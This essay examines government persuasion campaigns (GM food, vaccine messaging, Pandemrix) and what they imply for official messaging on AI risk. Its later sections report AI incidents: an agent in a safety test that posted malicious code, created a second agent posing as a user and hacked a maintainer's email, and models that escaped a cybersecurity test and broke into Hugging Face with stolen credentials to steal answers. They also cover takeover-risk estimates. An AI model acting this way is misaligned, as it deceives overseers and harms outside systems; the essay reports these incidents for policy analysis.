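Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most food in the United States, $7.5 million over three years to teach consumers about agricultural biotechnology, or a little over two cents per American. The first $3 million came after industry representatives had lobbied Congress, according to *FDA education initiative on agricultural biotechnology*, by the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group.

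The FDA's *Agricultural Biotechnology Education and Outreach Initiative* describes "Feed Your Mind", a campaign that began in March 2020 and offers fact sheets, videos and school lessons. Its stated goal is to increase understanding, which would make it public information. However, *GMO acceptance a main goal of FDA's Feed Your Mind educational materials*, from the industry news site Bio.News, described the aim as greater acceptance.

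The choice of topics gives some support to the industry's reading. Congress had asked for information on the environmental, nutritional, food safety, economic and humanitarian effects of biotechnology. CSPI's *Feed Your Mind*, a review of the new website, praised the material on safety but found little or nothing on economic effects, such as exports that stop because the buying country has not approved a crop, or the effects on farmers who want to keep GM plants out of their fields. CSPI thought that a newcomer who read the whole site would learn little about why GM food was controversial, and suspected that this might be intentional.

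A more innocent explanation may be that the FDA's staff wrote about food safety because that is their expertise. But the departments responsible for agriculture and the environment also worked on the programme, and the gap favoured the industry either way. The Senate bill for a national AI awareness campaign could have the same problem.

The FDA ran more than 40 focus groups and tested drafts for clarity, but it does not report measuring whether the programme changed what people knew or thought. No published evaluation appears to have measured this either. CSPI noted that the agency had not announced any campaign to tell people the website existed.

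### Labels in Vermont

From 1 July 2016, Vermont required food companies to label genetically modified packaged food with wording such as "produced using genetic engineering". A federal law overrode the rule within weeks, but the labels stayed on shelves for months.

Scientific organisations had opposed mandatory labels because shoppers might read them as warnings. Cass Sunstein and the economist Jayson Lusk had expected the same. Lusk explains in *GMO labels* that the results changed this view.

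Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, used 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the country, collected before and after the labels appeared. They compared the change in Vermont with the change elsewhere over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (favourable) to 5 (unfavourable). Vermont's average fell from 3.85 to 3.62 while the average elsewhere rose from 3.23 to 3.27, so opposition in Vermont fell by about 0.28 points relative to the rest of the country.

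The paper's main figure is larger, a 19% fall in opposition. It comes from a version of the analysis that also allows for different trends in each place, in which the estimated effect is 0.59 points. Kolodinsky and Lusk divided 0.59 by 3.08, the score after the labels appeared. Dividing by 3.67, the score their model implies without labels, gives 16%. Neither percentage is the share of opponents who changed their minds, since a scale that starts at 1 has no true zero.

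The averages for each survey are more revealing:

| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016 (labels on shelves) | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 (labels on shelves) | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

By March 2017 the gap was almost the same as in 2014. The estimated effect therefore depends heavily on two surveys, one just before the labels, when opposition was unusually high, and one just after, when it was unusually low. The larger estimate of 0.59 also depends on assuming that opposition in Vermont, which rose before the labels, would have kept rising without them.

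The two sets of surveys also asked different questions. Vermonters said by telephone whether they supported or opposed GM food, while people elsewhere said online how worried they were that it would harm their health in the next two weeks. The method removes any constant difference between the questions, but it does not correct for support and worry changing at different rates. Vermonters were also no more likely to report seeking or seeing information about genetic engineering after the labels appeared than before. This makes it less likely that other publicity caused the change, but it also raises the question of how many people noticed the labels.

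The study is good evidence that labels did not cause the alarm their critics predicted, weaker evidence that they reduced opposition, and weaker still that any reduction lasted. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give people a sense of control but say their data cannot show why attitudes changed. The idea fits Slovic's finding that people judge hazards partly by whether they face them voluntarily. The later national labels use the less familiar word "bioengineered", which may give shoppers less control if they do not recognise it.

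### Objections that safety messages do not answer

Even a perfect safety message would have addressed only some objections to GM food. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) reported that people's unease went beyond the technology. A farmer who fears depending on one company for seed, or a shopper who wants to know what is in the packet, can accept that GM food is safe to eat and still oppose it. When officials answer such people with toxicology, those people may reasonably conclude that officials have ignored their concerns.

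A label does not answer these objections either, but it lets people act on them. Shoppers can avoid a product over concerns about health, Monsanto or religion without the government having to know which. However, labelling is expensive because GM and conventional crops must be kept apart. It can also reduce choice for people who would buy GM food, since shops that fear losing customers may stop selling it.

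Many objections to AI also have little to do with whether the technology is safe. Some people fear losing their jobs, while others dislike the power AI gives a few companies or object that developers trained their models on people's work without asking. Trump's assurance about robots would not satisfy any of them, even if it were certain to be true. A government could do more for creators by giving them a right to refuse the use of their work in training than by improving its messaging.

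Labels could help with consent, but only where people have an alternative. A shopper who sees a label on genetically modified soup can buy a different tin, but someone who learns that an AI system will decide their benefits claim gains no control unless they can ask for a person to decide it instead. Labels would not let anyone opt out of the effects of a lost job market or an AI catastrophe, so people can exercise control over those only through politics.

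Governments promoting AI also lack the best argument that promoters of GM food had, which was that regulators had assessed particular products one at a time and independent scientists had reviewed years of evidence about them. Regulators and scientists could similarly conclude that a hospital's scan-reading system is safe, but they have not reached that conclusion about the most advanced AI models.

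## What does vaccine communication show?

Vaccines are the best case for state persuasion. Trials on thousands of people have shown large benefits, and someone who gets vaccinated often protects others as well. A government that urges parents to vaccinate against measles is much better justified than one that told people a reactor could not melt down. Researchers have also run randomised experiments on vaccine messages, so the evidence on how people react when officials correct a myth, frighten them or admit a drawback is better for vaccines than for nuclear power or GM food.

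### Do corrections backfire?

The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine does not cause autism, but many parents have heard that it does. In June and July 2011, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, randomly divided 1,759 American parents into five groups. One group read the evidence against a link with autism, taken almost word for word from the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Three other groups read about the dangers of the three diseases, read a mother's account of her baby's stay in hospital with measles, or saw pictures of sick children. The fifth group read about feeding birds, as a control.

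None of the four messages made parents more willing to give the vaccine to a future child. The correction did change beliefs. Among the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, an estimated 5.1% strongly agreed that some vaccines cause autism after the correction, compared with 8.9% without it. But an estimated 45% of these parents were very likely to vaccinate after the correction, compared with 70% without it. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that parents who lost one reason for their doubts defended those doubts by thinking of other reasons.

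The mother's story was about the disease, but it also raised the share of these doubtful parents who thought the vaccine was very likely to cause serious side effects, from 7.7% to 13.8%. Reading about one danger to a child may make other dangers seem more likely.

The drop from 70% to 45% is alarming, but it comes from a third of the sample split five ways, or only about 117 parents per message. Their average score was in the middle of the attitude scale, so they were not committed opponents of vaccines. In *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents* (2017), researchers gave an autism correction to some of 585 parents and found that it did not lower their intention to vaccinate.

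Another backfire effect also failed to replicate. In *Misinformation lingers in memory* (2017), a study of 120 people, Pluviano and colleagues found that those given a booklet setting ten vaccine myths beside the facts believed the myths more a week later than a control group did. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson repeated the study with 380 British adults in *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023), asking seven questions about each outcome because answers to a single question are often unreliable. The booklet reduced false beliefs, and none of the messages increased them, even one that only listed the myths and labelled them as myths.

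Officials therefore have little reason to leave a false claim unanswered for fear of spreading it. Checking the effects of a correction is still useful, as Nyhan and colleagues advise, because a parent can accept the correction and still not make a vaccination appointment.

### What happens when officials admit drawbacks?

A ministry that mentions a vaccine's side effects may put some people off vaccination, but it may also seem more honest. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested both possibilities on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague messages about a vaccine, and others read specific messages that disclosed either its good features or its bad ones.

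Disclosing the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make them more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen calls the hesitancy caused by openness "reason-based". If someone hesitates over a known side effect, officials can still explain why the vaccine is worth having. That is harder if the person suspects a cover-up.

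Openness about vaccines does not always reduce acceptance. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 2,928 British adults, recruited in April 2021, who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. One group read a text adapted from the National Health Service's website, which encouraged vaccination and called the vaccines "safe and effective". Another read a longer version that presented vaccination as a choice. It gave the results of a typical trial and the rates of common side effects, and said that nobody knew how long protection would last.

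People who read the persuasive text and people who read the balanced one were about equally willing to get vaccinated. Average trust in the two texts was also similar, at 5.28 out of 7 for the persuasive text and 5.39 for the balanced one. People who doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced text more and felt less angry reading it. Only the most enthusiastic, about 14% of the sample, trusted the persuasive text slightly more. Petersen and colleagues had found a fall in acceptance, which Kerr and colleagues' balanced text may have avoided by presenting the side effects alongside evidence of how well the vaccines worked.

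Kerr and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on 1,034 people about building a new nuclear power plant. Readers trusted the balanced text more, by 4.92 to 4.70, but this time those who read the persuasive text, which was based on government policy documents, were more in favour of the plant. The researchers had not asked about support beforehand, so they could not tell whether the persuasive text had raised it or the balanced text had lowered it. Either way, a ministry that cared only about support would have chosen the persuasive text, even though readers trusted it less.

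These experiments recorded people's reactions straight after reading, but a message that seems successful then can fail when the facts change. In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine an official announcing a new COVID-19 vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Half read that the official confirmed it was 60% effective. The rest read that the official said it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Everyone then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%.

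At first, trust and willingness to get vaccinated were equally high after either announcement. Both fell in both groups after the bad news, but the drops were about a third of a standard deviation larger among people who had heard the confident announcement. The range was also wrong, since 40% lies outside it, but it had prepared people for a change. However, the scenario was imaginary, and the bad news arrived within minutes.

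### "We Can Do This"

The largest recent test outside the laboratory was a campaign by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). According to GAO's *COVID-19 Information on HHS's Public Education Campaign* (2022), its main goals were to inform people about preventing the spread of the virus and to increase acceptance of vaccines. The second goal makes it a persuasion campaign. It cost $911 million and ran from August 2020 to June 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *HHS spent $911 million on COVID-19 propaganda, House report finds*. The vaccine advertisements, under the slogan "We Can Do This", began in April 2021 and by late September had reached more than 90% of American adults, about 21 times each.

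*The Initial Relationship Between the … Campaign and Vaccine Uptake* (Williams, Kranzler and colleagues, 2023) combined surveys of 3,642 adults with weekly counts of online advertisements in 204 media markets. It reported that people were 125% more likely to get a first dose in a given week when advertising in their area had gone from a sharp fall to a sharp rise.

That figure compares a fall of 30,000 advertising impressions per 100,000 people with a rise of 30,000. Changes that large were unusual, since the standard deviation of the weekly change was about 14,000. The researchers' coefficient implies about 22% higher odds of vaccination for a rise of one standard deviation, which is a useful effect if advertising caused it. But the campaign sent extra advertisements to places with more hesitant people and took local vaccination rates into account, so the analysis depends on the researchers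 having allowed for everything else that differed between places and weeks.

In a later analysis, *Benefit-Cost Analysis of the HHS COVID-19 Campaign*, Turner, Kranzler and colleagues made stronger claims about the campaign's effects in the year to March 2022. According to Healio's *COVID-19 public education campaign by HHS saved more than 50,000 lives* (2024), they estimated that the campaign led to about 55.9 million additional vaccine doses and saved 51,675 lives. MediaPost reported a benefit to society of $89.54 for every dollar spent.

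If each person the campaign persuaded took two or three doses, 55.9 million doses would mean that it persuaded 19 to 28 million people, or 7% to 11% of American adults. The average political advertisement in the 2016 experiments moved voting intentions by less than one percentage point. A campaign that people saw 21 times, for a free vaccine during a deadly pandemic, could well have a much larger effect, but an estimate this large needs a stronger design. It also needs evaluators with less at stake, because the researchers on both studies worked for HHS, which paid for the campaign, or for Fors Marsh, which helped develop it.

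The campaign's critics also had a stake. In October 2024, two weeks before a presidential election, the Republican majority on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published its *Assessment of the Department of Health and Human Services' COVID-19 public health campaign*. In a passage reproduced on the website Health & Freedom, the committee said the CDC guidance the campaign relied on had gone beyond the vaccines' emergency authorisation by stating "without evidence" that they were highly effective against transmission. It said this claim had damaged confidence in vaccines and the CDC's credibility.

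The first part of this criticism is stronger. The trials behind the authorisation measured whether vaccinated people fell ill, and provided little evidence on whether they infected others. Officials had a particular reason to overstate the effect on transmission despite the weak evidence, because protecting others makes vaccination more than a private choice and was therefore the strongest justification for persuading people.

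It is harder to show that the overstatement caused the loss of confidence. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and 61% of those felt that important information was missing. This fits the committee's account, but people who already distrust a vaccine may be inclined to blame the officials who promoted it.

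The charges could all be true. The campaign may have saved thousands of lives, though perhaps fewer than its evaluators estimated, and also overstated one claim, which later reduced trust in the CDC.

Such complaints can also reverse political direction. In May 2026, House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats accused Jay Bhattacharya, the CDC's most senior political official, of suppressing a study that had found COVID-19 vaccines cut hospital admissions by about half in the previous winter (*Democrats Demand Answers on Trump Administration's Suppression of COVID-19 Vaccine Efficacy Data*, 2026). If the accusation is right, the CDC went from overselling vaccines under one president to underselling them under the next.

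### How Denmark answered a vaccine scare

Denmark added a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, to its childhood programme in 2008. Almost every family accepted it until 2013, when newspapers and social media began to spread worries about side effects. According to *Decline in HPV-vaccination uptake in Denmark*, the decline in vaccination levelled off in 2014 but sped up after March 2015, when Danish television showed "The vaccinated girls", a documentary about girls who blamed the vaccine for lasting illness. Large studies have not found that the vaccine causes such illness. News stories about falling vaccination then gave people another reason to worry.

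*Stronger responders* found that the decline was steeper among girls from high-income municipalities, which had also been the first to use the vaccine when it came on sale in 2006. The deficit model would instead predict the steepest fall among people with the least education and money. Families who follow health news closely may respond quickly to both good and bad news about a vaccine.

In 2017 the Danish health authorities and their partners started a campaign to restore HPV vaccination rates. *Vaccination against HPV* explains that they first found out who decided whether a child was vaccinated, which was usually the mother. They then held group interviews with many mothers, who said they lacked clear information and a clear recommendation from organisations they trusted. In response, the campaign produced material for different groups of parents and used social media. Organisations of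 doctors, nurses and cancer patients supported it, so parents could hear the same advice from outside the government.

Vaccination recovered, but nobody can tell how much of that was due to the campaign, because it covered the whole country and the scare might have faded anyway. The campaign is still a good model of persuasion, because officials tried to get more girls vaccinated by answering the questions that had stopped parents from agreeing to it.

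Officials can also listen to people to find threats to a campaign. *Social Media Insights Into the Human Papillomavirus Vaccination Catch-Up Campaign* reports an analysis of 821 posts and 5,157 comments made during a Dutch campaign for young adults in 2023 and 2024. Researchers sorted the comments into ten themes, including doubts about whether the vaccine was the safest and most effective protection, and rated each theme by the risk it posed to the campaign. Such ratings help officials decide what to answer first, but they put sensible questions and wild rumours on the same scale, so a sensible question may be rated a greater risk than a rumour.

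### Pandemrix, when the worry was right

Danish parents worried about a harm that researchers could not find. In 2009, several governments promoted a vaccine that did cause a rare, serious illness that nobody had expected.

The vaccine was Pandemrix, which GlaxoSmithKline made against swine flu. *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events* reports a total of over 31 million doses, mainly in Europe. Sweden recommended the vaccine to its entire population, and about 1.5 million Swedish children received it. Finland had no other vaccine against the pandemic. In some children and teenagers, the vaccine triggered narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day. A Finnish study found that vaccinated children aged 4 to 19 were about 13 times as likely to develop it as unvaccinated children.

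The warning about narcolepsy came from a doctor rather than from official monitoring. European regulators had asked countries to watch for certain side effects after vaccination, but narcolepsy was not on the list, according to *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in … Childhood Narcolepsy*. The Finnish doctor Markku Partinen suspected a link in one child in December 2009, and Finnish neurologists discussed it the following February, as described in *Narcolepsy and H1N1 influenza immunology a decade later*. The same paper dates the public's learning of it to August 2010, long after the vaccination campaigns had ended.

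Researchers in several countries then estimated between 1.4 and 8 extra cases for every 100,000 vaccinated children. Even at 8 in 100,000, a trial that gave the vaccine to 5,000 children would have only 0.4 extra cases on average, and about two in three such trials would have none. Officials in 2009 could not have known about narcolepsy, but they could have known, and told people, that the trials were too small to reveal such a rare harm.

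Sweden accepted responsibility, but its compensation was not generous. According to *A Dialogue about Vaccine Side Effects*, the state attributed about 440 of 740 reported cases to the vaccine. A boy who fell ill at six received 5,000 euros for pain and suffering and 7,000 for disability. He takes medicine day and night and still needs two naps a day. The pandemic was mild, and the authorities estimated that mass vaccination had saved about 60 lives in Sweden.

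Even the number of people who developed narcolepsy because of the vaccine is uncertain. According to *Characterization of the Increase in Narcolepsy following the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic in Sweden*, the Swedish regulator lowered its estimate in 2020 to between 150 and 200 cases, after subtracting cases that would have occurred without the vaccine. To receive compensation, people had to show that their symptoms had begun within two years of vaccination. This was hard for teenagers whose families had mistaken their sleepiness for normal adolescence.

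These families did what Swedish officials asked and became ill, in the words of *Quality of life and trust among young people with narcolepsy*, "as a consequence of their trust" in an official campaign. Nobody had lied to them, so an apology for lying would have made no sense. The state owed them a quick investigation, public acknowledgement and money, and it took longest to provide the money.

### Acceptance now or trust later

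An official who leaves out a drawback may gain some acceptance at once and lose trust later, if people find out. Whether this pays depends on three numbers. Suppose that leaving out a side effect raises vaccination by 3 percentage points, and that if people discover the omission, vaccination in the next campaign falls by 12 points. Judged only by the number of people vaccinated, the omission pays if

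3 > (chance of discovery) × 12

which means a chance of discovery below 25%. If the lost trust would damage two later campaigns equally, the chance has to be below 12.5%.

The experiments suggest the immediate gain from vague or persuasive messages is often smaller than officials expect. Vague reassurance gained nothing in Petersen and colleagues' study, nor did the persuasive text in Kerr and colleagues' vaccine study. The chance of discovery is also high, because doctors, journalists and regulators keep studying a vaccine for years. So even an official who cares only about vaccination rates usually loses little by being honest about vaccines.

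A fast and deadly outbreak may be an exception, because a 3-point gain might save many lives within weeks and seem worth a later loss of trust. The omission is also more tempting than it should be, because the minister who benefits from the gain may have left office before trust falls.

### When there are no trials

No trial can measure the chance that people will lose control of AI. Testers can find out whether a particular model deceives them or breaks out of a test environment. But these tests, like small vaccine trials, may miss problems that are rare, slow to appear or unexpected.

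The main practical reason for honesty, the risk of being found out, is weaker for AI than for vaccines. Evidence against Pandemrix became public ten months after Finland began using it, but proof that an assurance about AI takeover was wrong might come too late to matter. In the calculation above, the chance of discovery in time then falls towards zero, and almost any gain from reassurance seems worth having. A government that exaggerates the danger is also safe from discovery, because it will be decades before anyone can refute a warning about 2100.

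AI policy also resembles Kerr and colleagues' nuclear experiment more than their vaccine one, because people have to decide together what to allow and many have not made up their minds. In the nuclear experiment, the one-sided text produced more support, so a ministry that wants support for AI has more to gain from leaving out information than one that wants people to get vaccinated.

Smaller events could still show that a ministry had been overconfident. If it had promised in June 2026 that AI systems could not escape their developers' tests, OpenAI's disclosure the next month would have left it in the same position as the official who confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective. A ministry that had called escapes unlikely but possible would probably have lost less trust.

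However, honesty about AI may also lose more trust at the start. Batteux and colleagues' cautious official could offer a range of 50% to 70%. In an earlier study that they cite, officials who said they were "not sure exactly how effective" a vaccine would be lost trust, and fewer people were willing to be vaccinated. An honest statement about AI catastrophe is closer to the second case, since experts' estimates range from almost zero to more than half. Explaining why the range is so wide would probably help, and Batteux and colleagues' official did this. Oxman and colleagues add that people are more likely to accept a change of policy if the authorities were open about the uncertainty when they made the original policy.

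They also warn that hiding uncertainty can inhibit research. Partinen noticed an unexpected side effect, and other neurologists were willing to discuss it. An engineer who notices something equally unexpected in an AI system will find it harder to get colleagues to discuss it if the government has already told the country that such worries are a hoax.

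## What can campaigns do to warnings of AI catastrophe?

Many of the people who warned of AI catastrophe in 2026 had spent their careers building AI or trying to make it safe. A government campaign can change how the public receives such warnings. The harm this does depends partly on how likely the warnings are to be right.

### Who is warning, and on what grounds

Paul Christiano helped invent the method that trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and later led AI safety work at the US AI Safety Institute. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would make the decisions that humans make now, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. He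 thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that he also gave a one in three chance that an AI system powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. The two figures are consistent if such a system would have about a 30% chance of taking over.

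Christiano used to be less worried about AI. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) notes that he had long expected AI to improve fairly gradually and people to make it safe. A warning from someone who has become more worried is stronger evidence than the same warning from someone who has always been alarmed.

His main reason for worry is how companies train AI. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Christiano and Hinton argued that training rewards a system for getting a high score rather than for helping people, and that systems are learning to cheat. Christiano's example was a safety test by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human who maintained the code got in the way, the agent created a second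 agent, which posed as an ordinary user and said the request was reasonable. The first agent also hacked the maintainer's email.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement described a "real risk" that AI will improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it (reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

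The statement followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had hacked Hugging Face. Nolan explains that the models were taking a cybersecurity test. They used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials to steal the answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

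### Reasons for doubt

In both incidents, the models were trying to get a better score or finish a task, not to take over anything, and people found out what they had done. A takeover would require a system to plan for much longer and to keep winning after people had noticed. The incidents show that models will deceive people and break into computers to reach a goal, which makes the warnings more plausible but doesn't show that a takeover is close.

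*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gave a broader reason for doubt. It argued that organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and that a capable system has only as much power as people give it, so companies can limit what AI may do, as they do with employees. According to Patel's summary, Christiano replied that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still become too capable for humans to control. The disagreement is largely about whether a system could gain power that nobody had given it, as one did on a small scale in the Hugging Face break-in.

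Some people doubt the motives of those who warn, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. Christiano has recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Signing a statement is also easy when it commits nobody to anything, and the signatories disagree with one another, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. However, people who believe their own warnings might still keep working on AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view in the industry that no company can risk slowing down alone.

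Researchers' past silence is not good evidence against the warnings. David Krueger, a machine learning professor in Montreal, told Canada's parliament that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers.

The warnings could be badly wrong, but the people giving them have relevant knowledge, state their reasons and can point to incidents, so a government owes them a response that addresses the evidence.

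### Reassurance when there may be no second try

Hinton thinks the public must understand the dangers of AI to put "counter pressure" on politicians, according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?*. If he is right, a campaign that calms people about those dangers also makes it easier for politicians to postpone precautions.

With most hazards, a country can recover from postponing precautions. If a reassurance campaign delays a seat-belt law by three years, people die unnecessarily, but evidence builds up and the law eventually passes. Suppose, however, that the risk of permanently losing control of AI is 3% a year, and that precautions would remove it. The chance of getting through three years safely without them is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 91%, so a three-year delay would carry about a 9% chance of leaving no opportunity to correct the mistake.

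An earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, gives some evidence that official reassurance can lead people to drop precautions. In early 2009, many small tremors shook the city, and a local technician alarmed people by predicting a large earthquake. The head of Italy's civil protection agency arranged a meeting of experts, which he described in a wiretapped phone call as a media operation. Before the experts met, his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, recorded a television interview in which he said there was no danger and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

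Some relatives said their families used to go outside after a tremor but stayed indoors that night because of the reassurance. A court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter. Appeal judges cleared the experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. The experts were right that nobody could predict the earthquake, and the technician's method did not work. But if officials had said only that nobody could predict an earthquake, residents would still have had a reason to sleep outside, which the assurance that there was no danger took away.

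The objection to applying this to AI is that governments can take precautions without public pressure. Trump called AI takeover a hoax but still asked companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). He also commissioned a report on the risks. States have passed AI safety laws, and in September the lawmakers behind three of them urged companies to agree on a slower pace, according to a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

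This is a fair objection to the claim that reassurance stops all precautions, but it is weaker for expensive ones. ABC News reports that the administration had not said how it would monitor the voluntary pact, and people who believe the danger is a hoax have little reason to ask about monitoring.

### Turning a question of fact into a badge of loyalty

The law professor Dan Kahan studied why people with different values disagree about facts. His explanation, called cultural cognition, is that people tend to accept claims about risk that fit the values of the groups they belong to. An ordinary person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but they may lose friends if they hold an opinion their group rejects.

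In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed 1,500 Americans descriptions of fictional scientists with excellent qualifications. Some read that a scientist considered climate change a serious, established risk, and others read that the same scientist, with the same qualifications, thought the evidence unsettled. When the scientist warned of the risk, people with individualistic values were more than 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian values to call him an expert. When he doubted it, egalitarians were more than 50 points less likely than individualists to call him one.

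Kahan did not think such divisions were inevitable. Hepatitis B and HPV both spread through sex, and American doctors introduced vaccines against both. The hepatitis B vaccine caused little political conflict, and parents mostly heard about it from their children's doctors. The HPV vaccine became a partisan issue after parents heard about it from news of a company lobbying states to make it compulsory for girls. Kahan and colleagues (2017) later produced a similar division in an experiment. Americans of different politics mostly agreed about the danger of the Zika virus, but those who read articles blaming its spread on climate change or immigrants were more divided.

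Trump's "hoax" posts resemble those articles. Basu wrote that they put a long debate about AI into the "partisan grammar" of Trump's movement, and noted that Trump has also called other things hoaxes, including the Epstein files. Supporters who dismissed those other issues may now feel that worrying about AI means siding with the people who raised them. If so, further evidence of danger may do little to persuade them, because they could treat it as part of the hoax.

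Some political scientists doubt that loyalty explains Kahan's results. James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that people who want the right answer would behave the same way if they trusted different sources. Even if they are right, a campaign could do damage by changing which sources people trust.

It is also too early to say that Americans have divided over AI in this way. The gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's polls opened before the posts, and the warnings still have supporters on both sides. Major figures from the left and the right signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. People who warn about AI can also make the issue more partisan. In December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a prominent figure on the left, declared AI a "national emergency"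 and asked Congress to ban superintelligence, as Giella reported. Conservatives who know little else about the subject may take his support as a reason to oppose a ban.

### Taking away the word for the danger

The 2025 call asked for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that companies could develop it safely. Its readers understood "superintelligence" to mean something that did not yet exist. Jason Blazakis writes in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) that the word suggests doomsday rather than abundance to people who fear the technology.

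A reader who applies the September order's definition of "Super Intelligence" to the 2025 call will think its signatories wanted to ban even spam filters. Sanders's proposal can be misread in the same way. An official who opposes the proposal can then ask why anyone would ban spam filters, and no longer needs to argue that advanced AI is safe.

The renaming can also make the danger sound as if it has already arrived and proved harmless. For example, the US standards agency's general web page about its AI work dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017). The agency last changed the page the day after Trump signed the order. A visitor could reasonably conclude that the government has been managing superintelligence for nine years without trouble.

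The new name could instead sharpen the debate. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, uses "artificial intelligence" as the broad term that covers spam filters, and "Super Intelligence" to mean persistent agents that pursue goals and outperform human experts in several ways. With that meaning, the name would direct attention to the systems that worry people most. The distinction is lost because of how the order defines the name, not because of the name itself.

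People who warn of AI catastrophe can also use other phrases, such as "AI that nobody could switch off", which most voters would understand more easily. The name "Super Intelligence" might even frighten people, since a "super" machine sounds harder to control than an "artificial" one. Pollsters could test this by asking two random halves of a sample the same question about losing control, using "AI" for one half and "Super Intelligence" for the other.

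### Warnings that do not come true

Governments can also damage serious warnings by overstating them. If officials warn of a catastrophe that does not happen, people may ignore the next warning. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and researchers have measured it best for weather warnings.

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that the expected number of deaths in a tornado was 12% to 29% higher in areas where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. However, when Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996, they found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether people evacuated. A hurricane takes days to arrive, so residents can check the forecast for themselves, but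 a tornado may leave them only minutes to decide whether to believe the siren.

AI catastrophe is more like the tornado in this respect, because most people cannot check the forecast. Unlike with the tornado, though, false alarms are hard to recognise, because a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of disaster expects nothing to happen nine times out of ten. Suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and one puts the risk at 10% a year and the other at 0.1%. After a year without a disaster, by Bayes' rule, your trust should shift only slightly, to 47% for the first and 53% for the second.

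A bolder forecast loses more trust when the predicted disaster doesn't happen. If the first forecaster had given a 70% chance of disaster within three years, three quiet years should reduce your trust in that forecaster to about 23%. Marcus Williams's reported forecast was that bold, but it was conditional, so quiet years will not count against it if governments regulate AI. Many people will probably think they do. The same happened with the "millennium bug", a flaw in how older computers stored dates. Engineers repaired many systems before 1 January 2000, little went wrong, and some people concluded that the danger had never been real.

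Officials could make this worse with confident language. In their September statement, the state lawmakers called coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. If companies keep racing and nothing terrible happens for five years, opponents will quote that sentence.

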